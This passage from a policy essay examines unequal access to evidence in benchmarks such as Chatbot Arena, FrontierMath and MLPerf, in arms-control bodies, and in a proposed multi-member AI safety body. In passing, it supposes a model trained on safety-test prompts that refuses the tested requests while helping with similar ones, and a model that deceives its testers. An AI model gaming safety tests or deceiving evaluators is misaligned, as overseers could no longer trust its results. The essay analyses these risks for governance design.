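Each additional private variant also gave its developer more of the prompts that visitors typed. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A developer that hosted its own model could keep every prompt the site sent to it, while one whose model ran on another company's computers could often request only 20% of the data involving that model.

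The site also showed some models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data over the whole period, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. The operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but listed only 47 as retired. This reduction affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of closed ones.

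Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors ask similar things from month to month. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

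| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the model's general knowledge. The gain was therefore specific to this kind of test. This is a particular worry for safety, because a model trained on prompts from a safety test could learn to refuse those requests and still help with similar ones that are not in the test.

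### What the operators disputed

The benchmark's operator, Arena (formerly LMSYS, then LMArena), argued in *Our Response* that private testing has little effect on scores. It calculated that picking the best of 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. In a technical comment, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. It considers helping a developer find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

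The operators are probably right that luck adds much less than 100 points. The two scores for the identical model, for example, were close enough for chance to explain the difference. Luck still matters when votes are few, because statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. An error of 11 points after 3,000 votes would be about 19 points after 1,000, the minimum the site currently requires for a listing.

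More votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the variant that visitors to this site happen to like. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, although people who used the public version did not find it that good. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the second-place version was customised to appeal to human voters. They added the public version as a separate entry.

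They also objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge rather than the live site, which does limit what the result shows. Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the live ranking, but the correlation might be weaker for models trained on the site's own data. The two sides disagree less about how the data was divided. The operators complained that an early figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models, and put the correct share at 40.9%. In the revised study, open-weight and fully open-source models together have 38.6%.

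The operators defended the policy's fairness by saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. They denied that the policy was secret, and Willison (2024) had quoted their rules on anonymous testing a year before the study. But they also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, so the earlier rules had presumably not made this clear, and a small developer unaware of the option could not have used it.

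In their reply, the benchmark's operators did not deny the main findings about access, which were that a few companies had tested many variants in private and that the largest developers had received much more data. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the operators confirmed they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release.

### What changed on Chatbot Arena

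The operators adopted some of the study's recommendations. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, they promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. If they tested a model before its release, they now mark its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. LMArena said that in September 2025, models with higher scores were still more likely to appear in a comparison. By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* typically gave public models the same chance, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

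LMArena did not adopt the two recommendations that would have limited private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many each developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. The April 2026 policy sets no fixed limit, and developers still privately receive the scores of unreleased models, along with conversation data they can use to improve their models. LMArena explained that it publishes scores only for models the public can use, so that people can verify the results. This is a reasonable concern, but the site could still publish how many variants each developer tested.

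Without that number, outsiders cannot correct a score properly. Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that outsiders would also need to know how similar the variants were, because near-copies give a developer fewer chances at a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer chose them before seeing any scores.

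Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming nobody had tested extra variants. A competitor that loses a place on such a leaderboard may therefore have good grounds to dispute the result without finding any hidden testing.

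### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Unequal access to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, came from a contract. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to all the questions and to all the solutions except those for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the test in detail, while its competitors could not.

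The public learned this in stages. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly name OpenAI as the funder. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. bruce noted in *bruce's shortform* that the 20 December version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch still did not say who owned the problems or had the solutions until people raised concerns.

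Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement either. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have communicated better. Its representative Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work", according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Some might have refused to contribute or asked for different terms if they had known.

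Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. But a developer with the solutions to a test could benefit without training on it, by privately scoring many versions of a model and seeing which kinds of problem each one failed. Competitors had no way to check whether OpenAI had done this.

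Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3, so Epoch could not use it to check the company's first results. The set makes a false score easier to detect, but it is small. Suppose a model solves 50% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has, and 40% of 50 equally difficult held-out problems. Chance could easily explain that gap, but it would be a much less likely explanation if the model solved only 30% of the held-out problems. Because OpenAI has the held-out questions, it could also pay mathematicians to solve them.

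Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. The scores matter less now that the best models solve nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems, but the case is still a useful warning about governance. Epoch ran the tests independently, but OpenAI controlled who could see the questions and when the public could learn of its role.

### How competitors review each other in MLPerf

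MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, organises it, and companies that make or rent out AI hardware use the results to win customers. Under the 2024 version of the MLPerf rules, competitors inspect each other's entries before the results become public.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deadline, at the end of week 0 | Companies submit their code and logs. Half an hour later, the chair sends every entrant a summary of all the results. |
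| Week 1 | Entrants read each other's code and file objections. Auditors submit their findings by Friday. |
| Week 2 | Companies answer the objections against them, and a review committee begins to decide. |
| Week 3 | Companies correct their entries or withdraw them, and the committee settles the final scores. |
| Week 4 | MLCommons publishes all the results at once. |

During the review, every entrant can see all the code and results, but the public can see none of it. Each company must review at least one other. The organisers rank companies by number of results and pair them off down the list, so required reviews are mostly between companies with similar numbers of results. A small company that wants to examine the largest one usually has to do so on its own initiative, but it needs no permission.

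An objection has to identify the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. It carries the name of the company that filed it, and others can add their names. The two sides first try to resolve the matter themselves. If they cannot, it goes to the review committee, where every entrant has a representative. The committee tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot, with each company and its subsidiaries sharing one vote. Companies may vote on objections to their own entries, because the rules rely on a balance of interests instead of excluding anyone with a conflict. A chair with no entry breaks ties. If no chair is willing and able to vote, a random number generator decides.

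If the committee upholds an objection, the company must fix its entry. If the fix is inadequate, the committee can ask the company to withdraw the entry or move it to a less restrictive category. The committee can overlook an error for the current round if the error changes performance by less than 2% in total and does not change the competitors' ranking. Two thirds of the entrants can also vote to depart from the rules or exclude an entry they consider deceptive.

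Audits add a second check. Companies in the stricter categories must run compliance tests on their own systems and explain any apparent problems. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang) lists steps for an auditor to follow but also lets the auditor examine anything else that looks suspicious. The audit report records each step and the company's response. Any MLCommons member can still challenge a result after publication. At least four chairs screen the complaint and, if they accept it, appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

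### Can a small company challenge a large one?

A small company's biggest advantage in MLPerf is that it does not have to justify a request for evidence. In many of the lawsuits that Cen and colleagues studied, challengers could not justify a request for inside information without already having some. MLPerf avoids this problem by making disclosure to competitors a condition of entry. A small company may not have enough chips to rerun a large competitor's test, but it can find an error by reading the code.

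It also knows when it will get an answer, because the committee has to settle objections before publication, when a large company still has a strong reason to correct its entry. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues had to collect data for months to show that private testing was widespread, and by then the scores had already influenced the public.

Equal votes also help. Nvidia dominated the September 2022 round of MLPerf Inference, but the 21 entrants also included start-ups such as Biren and Neural Magic (Russell, 2022, *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*). If each company has one vote, a start-up's vote counts as much as Nvidia's. This protection is weaker if many entrants sell systems built on the large company's chips, because they may vote with it to protect their own results.

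Membership rules and cost can limit which companies take part in a shared benchmark. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow only members and test partners to submit results for review, and require companies to describe any unreviewed result as unverified. Large tests can also be too expensive for small companies. The MLPerf training suite already included a test based on a model with 405 billion parameters, and in 2025 MLCommons added a version with 8 billion parameters that can run on a single server. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that this made the test accessible to more potential entrants.

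The evidence for MLPerf comes mainly from its rules. The committee's discussions and votes are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often small companies win objections against large ones. Companies can also withdraw poor results in week 3, after competitors have seen them, so the public may still see a favourable selection.

A shared AI body could copy the deadlines, the equal votes and the duty to answer objections before publication. Letting every competitor inspect everything would be harder, because safety test records, unlike the code behind a speed test, may contain dangerous details.

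## How have older international bodies handled unequal information?

International bodies have been able to give all their members the same evidence when it was collected by instruments the members had agreed on. When the evidence came from one member's intelligence services, the others mostly had to rely on the body's staff to check it. In both cases, members often saw enough to dispute a claim but had no way to get it settled.

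### Shared data on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has still built most of the treaty's monitoring network. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified (CTBTO, 2026). Their instruments record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere.

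A country that hosts a station also owns and operates it, so it could in principle tamper with the readings or hold them back. To make this harder, the treaty text published by the CTBTO puts the network under the authority of the organisation's permanent staff and requires hosts to follow agreed procedures for authenticating data. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, lets the staff enter stations to check the equipment. The 50 main seismic stations must send their data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, so a host has little opportunity to see the data before deciding what to send.

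The data centre must give every state "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the data, raw or processed. On request, it must also explain the techniques its staff used. The centre publishes lists of events and screens out those that look like earthquakes or non-nuclear blasts, but the protocol leaves states to judge whether any of the rest was a nuclear test. The protocol gives no reason for this, but governments were probably unwilling to let international staff make an accusation that could lead to sanctions. Under a similar rule, the staff of the five-member body would send A's test records to every member and point out unusual results, and each member would decide whether the model had passed.

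This is of limited use to a state without seismologists, so the protocol also provides help with analysis. A state can ask the centre's experts to study an event and help identify its source, free of charge within reasonable limits. The result counts as that state's own work, but every other state may see it. A state that has expertise but lacks computers can have its own software installed at the centre, or ask the centre to apply the state's screening criteria to every event.

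Even so, many states could not make full use of the data. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a programme of training and equipment that the organisation started in 2022, 26 years after the treaty opened for signature. One 2024 course in Vienna taught people from twelve countries, including Bolivia, Mauritania and Yemen, to retrieve and analyse the recordings. The data also helps with earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings, which gives a small country a reason to keep analysts employed between disputes over nuclear tests. E, the member with no specialists, might find it harder to justify hiring them if A's safety records were useful only when somebody challenged a result.

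Even with equal access, some states are better informed than others, because the treaty also lets them use their own satellites and other intelligence, and the richest states have far more of both.

### A dispute that nobody could settle

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American undersecretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied the same day that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later, a Chinese ambassador cited Floyd's statement in his country's defence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

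The United States then released more detail. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75, and said there was very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. Floyd now confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and these events were far below that level.

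Floyd's two statements are consistent, but a government without seismologists could easily have misread the first. Failing to detect a test is good evidence against a large explosion but very weak evidence against a small one. The ambassador quoted the statement accurately, but it did not rule out the kind of test that the United States had alleged.

Outside experts could at least examine the American claim. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, said in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. He added that the signal was weak and came from a single station. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examines the day's recordings by comparing waveforms to find weak signals. He lists three possibilities: an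 event too small for the network to detect, one that the data centre missed, or no event at all. He also notes that the detection threshold varies by region, and that a state could hide even a weapon-sized explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

The treaty contains a procedure for such a dispute, with short deadlines.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A state answers another's request to explain a suspicious event | 48 hours |
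| The staff tell all states about a request for an on-site inspection | 24 hours |
| The accused state gives the staff its explanation | 72 hours |
| The Executive Council votes on the inspection | 96 hours after the request |
| The inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspected state comments on the draft report | 48 hours |

A request for inspection may rest on the shared data, a state's own intelligence or both. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve it, so 22 could stop it by voting no or abstaining. The inspectors may not come from the requesting state or the inspected state. The inspected state can keep them away from sensitive places, but must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The final report goes to every state, describes how much access the inspected state gave and includes that state's comments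 as an annex. To discourage harassment, the council can suspend a state's right to request inspections if the state abuses it.

None of this was available in 2026, because the treaty is not in force. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, the organisation cannot pursue the American claim without inspections and formal requests for clarification, and the years since the alleged test make the matter harder to resolve. China and the United States have both declined to ratify the treaty, which would have let inspectors visit the site. A shared AI body could face the same problem if its members exchange test results before agreeing on how to settle disputes about them.

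### Agreed cameras over Europe and North America

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed it in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. By October 2019, its 34 members had carried out 1,500 flights, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2019).

On such flights, the observing state could use a better camera than it admits to, or the observed state could claim that the photographs were fake. The treaty text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library contains rules to prevent both. Every member may help certify an aircraft's sensors before their first use. The observed state can inspect a visiting aircraft before take-off and put its own monitors on board, or it can insist on supplying the aircraft itself. The crew may not transmit any data during the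 flight. Afterwards, the two sides seal the film together, and the side that does not develop it may send officials to watch.

If two cameras make duplicate films, the state that did not supply the aircraft chooses which one to keep. The state that supplied the aircraft therefore has little to gain from doctoring one film, since the other state may take the genuine one.

The observed state must allow flights over its whole territory. It gets at least 72 hours' notice and may propose route changes for reasons such as bad weather, but the changes must not prevent observation of any point. A state that prohibits a flight must explain why in writing to every member, not just the observer, within seven days.

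Any member can also buy copies of the images from any flight, made directly from the originals. This was most valuable to countries without reconnaissance satellites, because they could study pictures of a neighbour's army without asking the United States to share secret ones. They also knew which camera had taken the pictures.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could agree to share images because they had limited the cameras' resolution to about 30 centimetres. *Open Skies Treaty* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) points out that by 2017 anyone could buy more detailed satellite images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres. Members could adopt better sensors, but only within the treaty's limits and with the consent of all the others. The rules kept access equal, but the images became less useful compared with what was available elsewhere.

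The treaty was weaker when members disagreed about whether someone was obeying it. Any member can put an issue about the treaty on the agenda of a joint commission, which a member of the five-member body could not do if A controlled the agenda. But the commission decides by consensus, so a state accused of breaking the rules can block a decision against itself. The Congressional Research Service (2016) reported that, according to the US State Department, Russia refused flights over Chechnya and nearby areas and restricted them over Moscow and along part of its border with Georgia. The commission did not resolve these complaints. In 2018, a dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented members from agreeing on that year's flights, and the regular flights did not take place.

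The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left in December 2021. The remaining members can still fly over one another, but the treaty no longer covers the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. The treaty's checks had produced shared evidence of some refusals, but members could respond only by retaliating or leaving.

### Forged letters about uranium from Niger

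The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often had to judge evidence that its inspectors did not collect. In December 2002, the US State Department accused Iraq of hiding attempts to obtain uranium from Niger, which Iraq denied. The agency asked the United States for the evidence and received copies of the documents in early February 2003. Until then, neither the agency nor most members of the UN Security Council could do much to test the claim.

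The agency's staff obtained genuine letters from the government of Niger and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the alleged correspondence. One of the suspect letters carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

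The staff exposed the forgery about a month after receiving it, without much need for secret sources. They needed the documents, something genuine to compare them with and the skill to compare them. If the United States had provided copies in December, the Council would have known in January. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement. Earlier disclosure might not have prevented the war, because the decision to invade did not rest on these documents alone.

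The finding also covered only the evidence the agency had received. The British government said its own claim about Iraq and African uranium rested on separate intelligence, and an official British review in 2004 judged the uranium claim well founded. Other states could examine the forged letters but not this intelligence, so the dispute over the British claim continued after the dispute over the letters had ended.

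### The file that Iran could not keep

Several countries gave the IAEA material suggesting that Iran had studied how to make nuclear weapons, but Iran had trouble getting copies of it. The agency called this work the "alleged studies". It involved converting uranium, testing high explosives and modifying a missile to carry what might be a nuclear warhead.

The agency wanted Iran to answer the accusations in detail, but the countries that supplied the material had not allowed it to hand everything over. The agency explained in its May 2008 report that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. It had seen other documents without obtaining them. Its staff could describe the accusations to Iranian officials and show them part of the evidence, while Iran insisted the documents were forgeries.

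An accused state that can only look at a document cannot have its own experts examine it at length. It may also be unable to check whether the file has been altered or to search its own records for every name and date in it. Iran had an obvious motive to deny genuine evidence, though, and the supplying countries had reason to fear that full copies would reveal who had provided them. The agency could not resolve this by itself, and in 2009 it told its members that their limits on what it could show Iran were making detailed discussions harder.

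The agency did not reject the accusations just because copies were lacking. By 2011, it had compared material from more than ten countries with the results of its own work and judged the material credible overall. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills.

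Most governments could not examine the original files, so for them the assessment was only as reliable as the agency's staff. In the five-member body, suppose B secretly learns that A's model deceived its testers and shows the evidence only to the staff. The staff can question A, but C, D and E cannot check B's story, and A may be unable to refute it. A false accusation would be as hard to contest as a false claim of safety.

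### Why secrecy brings in more evidence

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines why governments give intelligence to an international body. A government may want others to know that a state is breaking the rules, but publishing the evidence can reveal a spy or show the violator how to hide better. An international body can lessen this problem if it can receive the evidence, analyse it and keep it secret.

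Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that states gave the IAEA and compared it with the agency's ability to protect such material. This ability improved after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them. Carnegie and Carson found that stronger protection led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is more direct evidence for their argument, because many other things can affect the number of suspected facilities, including the wider inspection powers the agency gained during the 1990s.

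Confidentiality gives the states with the best intelligence subtle influence, because they choose what the agency learns, and it conflicts with transparency towards other members. Suppose members hold ten reports of violations, two of them false. If the body had to circulate everything it received, they might hand over only four. If it kept the reports secret, they might hand over all ten, but only its staff could then spot the two false ones. Secrecy would help the body overall if the staff were good at spotting false reports, and could do serious damage if they were not.

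Secrecy also makes selective disclosure harder to notice. If a government reported violations by its rivals but not by its allies, other members would not see the pattern.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

In the 1990s, the UN faced the opposite danger, that information would flow from its inspectors to a member state. The Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few experts or intelligence sources of its own, so governments lent it staff and gave it information, and the United States provided U-2 reconnaissance flights.

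Foreign intelligence was useful to the commission. By 1995, the commission had evidence that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than it could account for. Iraq then admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, which it had denied for years. Without foreign intelligence, inspectors might have taken much longer to get that admission.

Iraq, which had to open its sites to inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), accused them of spying. In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had obtained intelligence for itself from an eavesdropping operation meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons. In March, the *Post* reported that American agents had also used the commission's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. American officials acknowledged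 helping the inspectors gather intelligence, but said the purpose was to uncover Iraq's weapons.

Iraq could complain to the Security Council, but the United States had a veto there. Other members could not easily find out what the Americans had learned, or whether the inspectors had chosen particular sites because of it. The reports did not show that UNSCOM's findings about weapons were false, but they gave governments that already distrusted the inspections a better reason to do so.

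UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff worked for the UN rather than their governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but did not want to give them any in return. This made it harder for one member to gain an advantage through the inspections, though governments may share less information if they get nothing back.

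AI companies already worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and they would have similar reason to distrust an evaluator employed by a foreign government. A rule against passing information to that government would reassure them only if they could tell that the evaluator was obeying it.

### Who gets to investigate an air crash?

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives other states rights in an air-accident investigation that one state controls. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, even if its own airline or air traffic controllers may have been at fault. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the state where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative to take part.

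These representatives may visit the crash site, examine the wreckage and suggest questions for witnesses. They are entitled to full access to relevant evidence as soon as possible, copies of important documents and a place at the reading of the flight recorders. They can join meetings where investigators discuss causes. In exchange, they must hand over the relevant information they have and may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the lead state's consent.

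Before publication, the lead state sends the draft report to these states and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It must then either change the report to include the substance of their comments or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments to the report. A representative therefore cannot veto a conclusion, but can make a reasoned disagreement known to the report's readers.

The investigation into the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX benefited from shared equipment and expertise. Ethiopia led the investigation because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. It lacked the equipment to read the flight recorders, so it sent them to France's accident investigation bureau. The United States took part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft there, and American investigators could bring company experts as advisers. Ethiopia had the wreckage and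 Boeing knew the most about the aircraft, so neither could have investigated as well alone.

Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about the causes of the crash. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed the aircraft's automatic flight-control software, which had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. The American investigators agreed that the software was part of the cause, but thought the report didn't adequately cover how the crew had responded. They also thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, while Ethiopia attributed the failure to an electrical fault.

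According to the American investigators, Ethiopia did not attach their latest comments to the report and linked instead to an earlier version. Nobody could compel Ethiopia to correct this, but the American and French investigators each published their own comments. Readers could then compare the arguments, keeping in mind that Ethiopia had an interest in defending its airline and pilots, and the United States in defending Boeing. The report had also taken almost four years, although the annex asks states to publish within twelve months if possible.

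States with no part in the aircraft or airline have fewer rights. Kenya lost 32 citizens in the crash, more than any other country. This entitled it to send an expert to visit the site, follow the investigation's progress, see factual information that Ethiopia had cleared for release and receive the final report, but not to examine all the evidence or comment on the draft report. A shared AI body that copied these rules would give the most access to the countries where developers build and operate models, and much less to countries whose people might suffer harm.

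### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of these methods depend on physical evidence that a host cannot keep within its borders. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion, but a training run produces no signal that would tell a foreign government what the model can do. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can observe the broad scale of each other's computing, for example through investment in chips or power supplies, but cannot reliably learn its details. They consider chips easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. In their assessment, states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to after about five years of serious work.

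Software is also much easier to copy than an aircraft. A member that receives a model's weights can run the model, change it or let someone steal it, while a photograph of a missile does not give a member the missile. The Open Skies rule that every member can have a copy of the evidence would therefore suit test logs better than models, provided the logs contained no dangerous instructions. An inspector would also need proof that the version tested was the one in use, perhaps without seeing the model's design.

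Digital evidence is in some respects easier to share than physical evidence. Investigators can damage wreckage while examining it, and only one laboratory can hold a flight recorder at a time. If A keeps a complete log of its safety test, the other four members can study identical copies at once, and E can return to its copy after hiring someone who can read it.

Private ownership is a further difficulty. The test-ban and Open Skies treaties bind governments, which mostly control their own nuclear sites and military airspace. AI is developed mainly by private companies with little oversight (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A government might promise to share safety records that it does not have and has no legal power to obtain. Even if it has that power, it may hesitate to let foreign competitors see the records of its country's most valuable company.

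Annex 13 is the closest precedent, because manufacturers hold much of the technical evidence about aircraft. But regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, so they already have records and authority over the manufacturer when an accident happens. Governments that rely on voluntary access to AI models may have neither. Kenya, for example, could exercise a right to see a developer's test records only if the developer's home government could make the company produce them.

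## Which rules let every member check and dispute a claim?

A member needs rights at every stage of a claim, from planning the test to voting on the claim, because a host can often block a right at one stage by controlling another stage. For example, if C may demand a repeat of A's test but nobody recorded how many runs A made, A can show C only the run that went well. Most rules that could help are proposals or come from other fields, so there is little direct evidence of how they would work in an AI safety body.

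Gruetzemacher and colleagues produced one of the first full designs for a multi-party AI safety body in 2023. Developers, independent evaluators and governments would deal with each other through an international consortium. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model, and the consortium would decide how demanding the tests should be, based mainly on the model's scale. It would divide the tests among accredited evaluators according to their strengths, and each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium could also set the evaluators' fees to give them a reason to test for neglected risks.

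Members with a conflict of interest might be limited to passive membership, with no part in making decisions or setting standards. A could then not vote on its own model. But A would still control the evidence, and the rule might also make B a passive member if B sells a competing model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators could reject a model without losing future work. They doubted this was realistic, because people in the field know each other too well.

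### Before the test: a register

A would enter every planned run in a register before starting it, with the model version, test, settings and pass mark. It would add the result afterwards, even if the run failed or crashed. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for independent evaluators, who would record a plan before testing, justify any later change to it, and keep the results of planned and exploratory tests separate.

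Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling patients. Some researchers still report different outcomes from the ones they registered, and readers notice only if they compare the two. A shared body would therefore need to assign someone to compare A's report with its entries in the register.

A could still rehearse in private, but rehearsing would not by itself make a registered run more likely to pass. If an unsafe model passes a run half the time, it still has a 50% chance of passing a registered run after five secret rehearsals, because A has to announce the run before it knows the result. Rehearsals would mainly help A choose an easy test or adjust the model until it passes. If they went badly, A might not register a test at all, so the body would have to require a registered test before it approves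 a model.

A register also has drawbacks. Testers often find dangerous behaviour by following up something odd, and they would do this less if they had to plan every step. The body could allow unplanned runs if testers label and report them. A could also use a detailed entry to learn in advance what other members intend to test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' tests need protection from the model's owner, just as the model needs protection from the evaluators. The body's staff could hold the exact prompts and show A only the test's subject and the computing time it needs.

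### During the test: joint teams and a secretariat

Members could learn more by helping to run the test than by reading about it. Government institutes have already run joint tests this way. Kalkar and colleagues would let several evaluators work together when none has enough expertise alone, as long as one remains accountable for the work. E, which has no specialists, could send an academic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that a consortium could find academics to help when evaluators are scarce.

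A could make a joint team useless by giving the visitors only minor tasks, such as writing test questions without ever running the model, or by rejecting people on security grounds until only those friendly to A remain. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. A shared body could adopt the same limit and add security as a separate ground, to be decided by someone other than A's own officials.

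Joint teams also increase the number of people who could leak secrets, and vetting them takes time. If C helped to design a test, it may also find it awkward to criticise the result, so the rules should state that members who take part keep their right to object.

A secretariat, the permanent staff of a shared body, could check A's work even when other members have nobody to send. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, as the best model for their consortium. The agency employs its own auditors to examine its member states' aviation systems.

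The secretariat needs its own access to the model and the logs. If it receives only what A sends, it is in the same position as C, D and E. A should not be able to switch off this access without every member learning of it. The host can still weaken the secretariat by lending it staff who expect to return to A, by insisting on long notice before each inspection, or by threatening its budget. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that governments could force decisions on a consortium by threatening to cut its funding. Their example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Some of the larger economies have sought influence in proportion to what they pay, mostly without success.

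### After the test: release and objections

If A sees the results a week before C, it can prepare its defence and announce a success before C has read them. Releasing the results to all members at the same time would prevent this, and MLPerf already does so for its entrants. But many evaluators show developers the results early. SecureBio, for example, shares its reports with developers before publication so that they can identify confidential business information.

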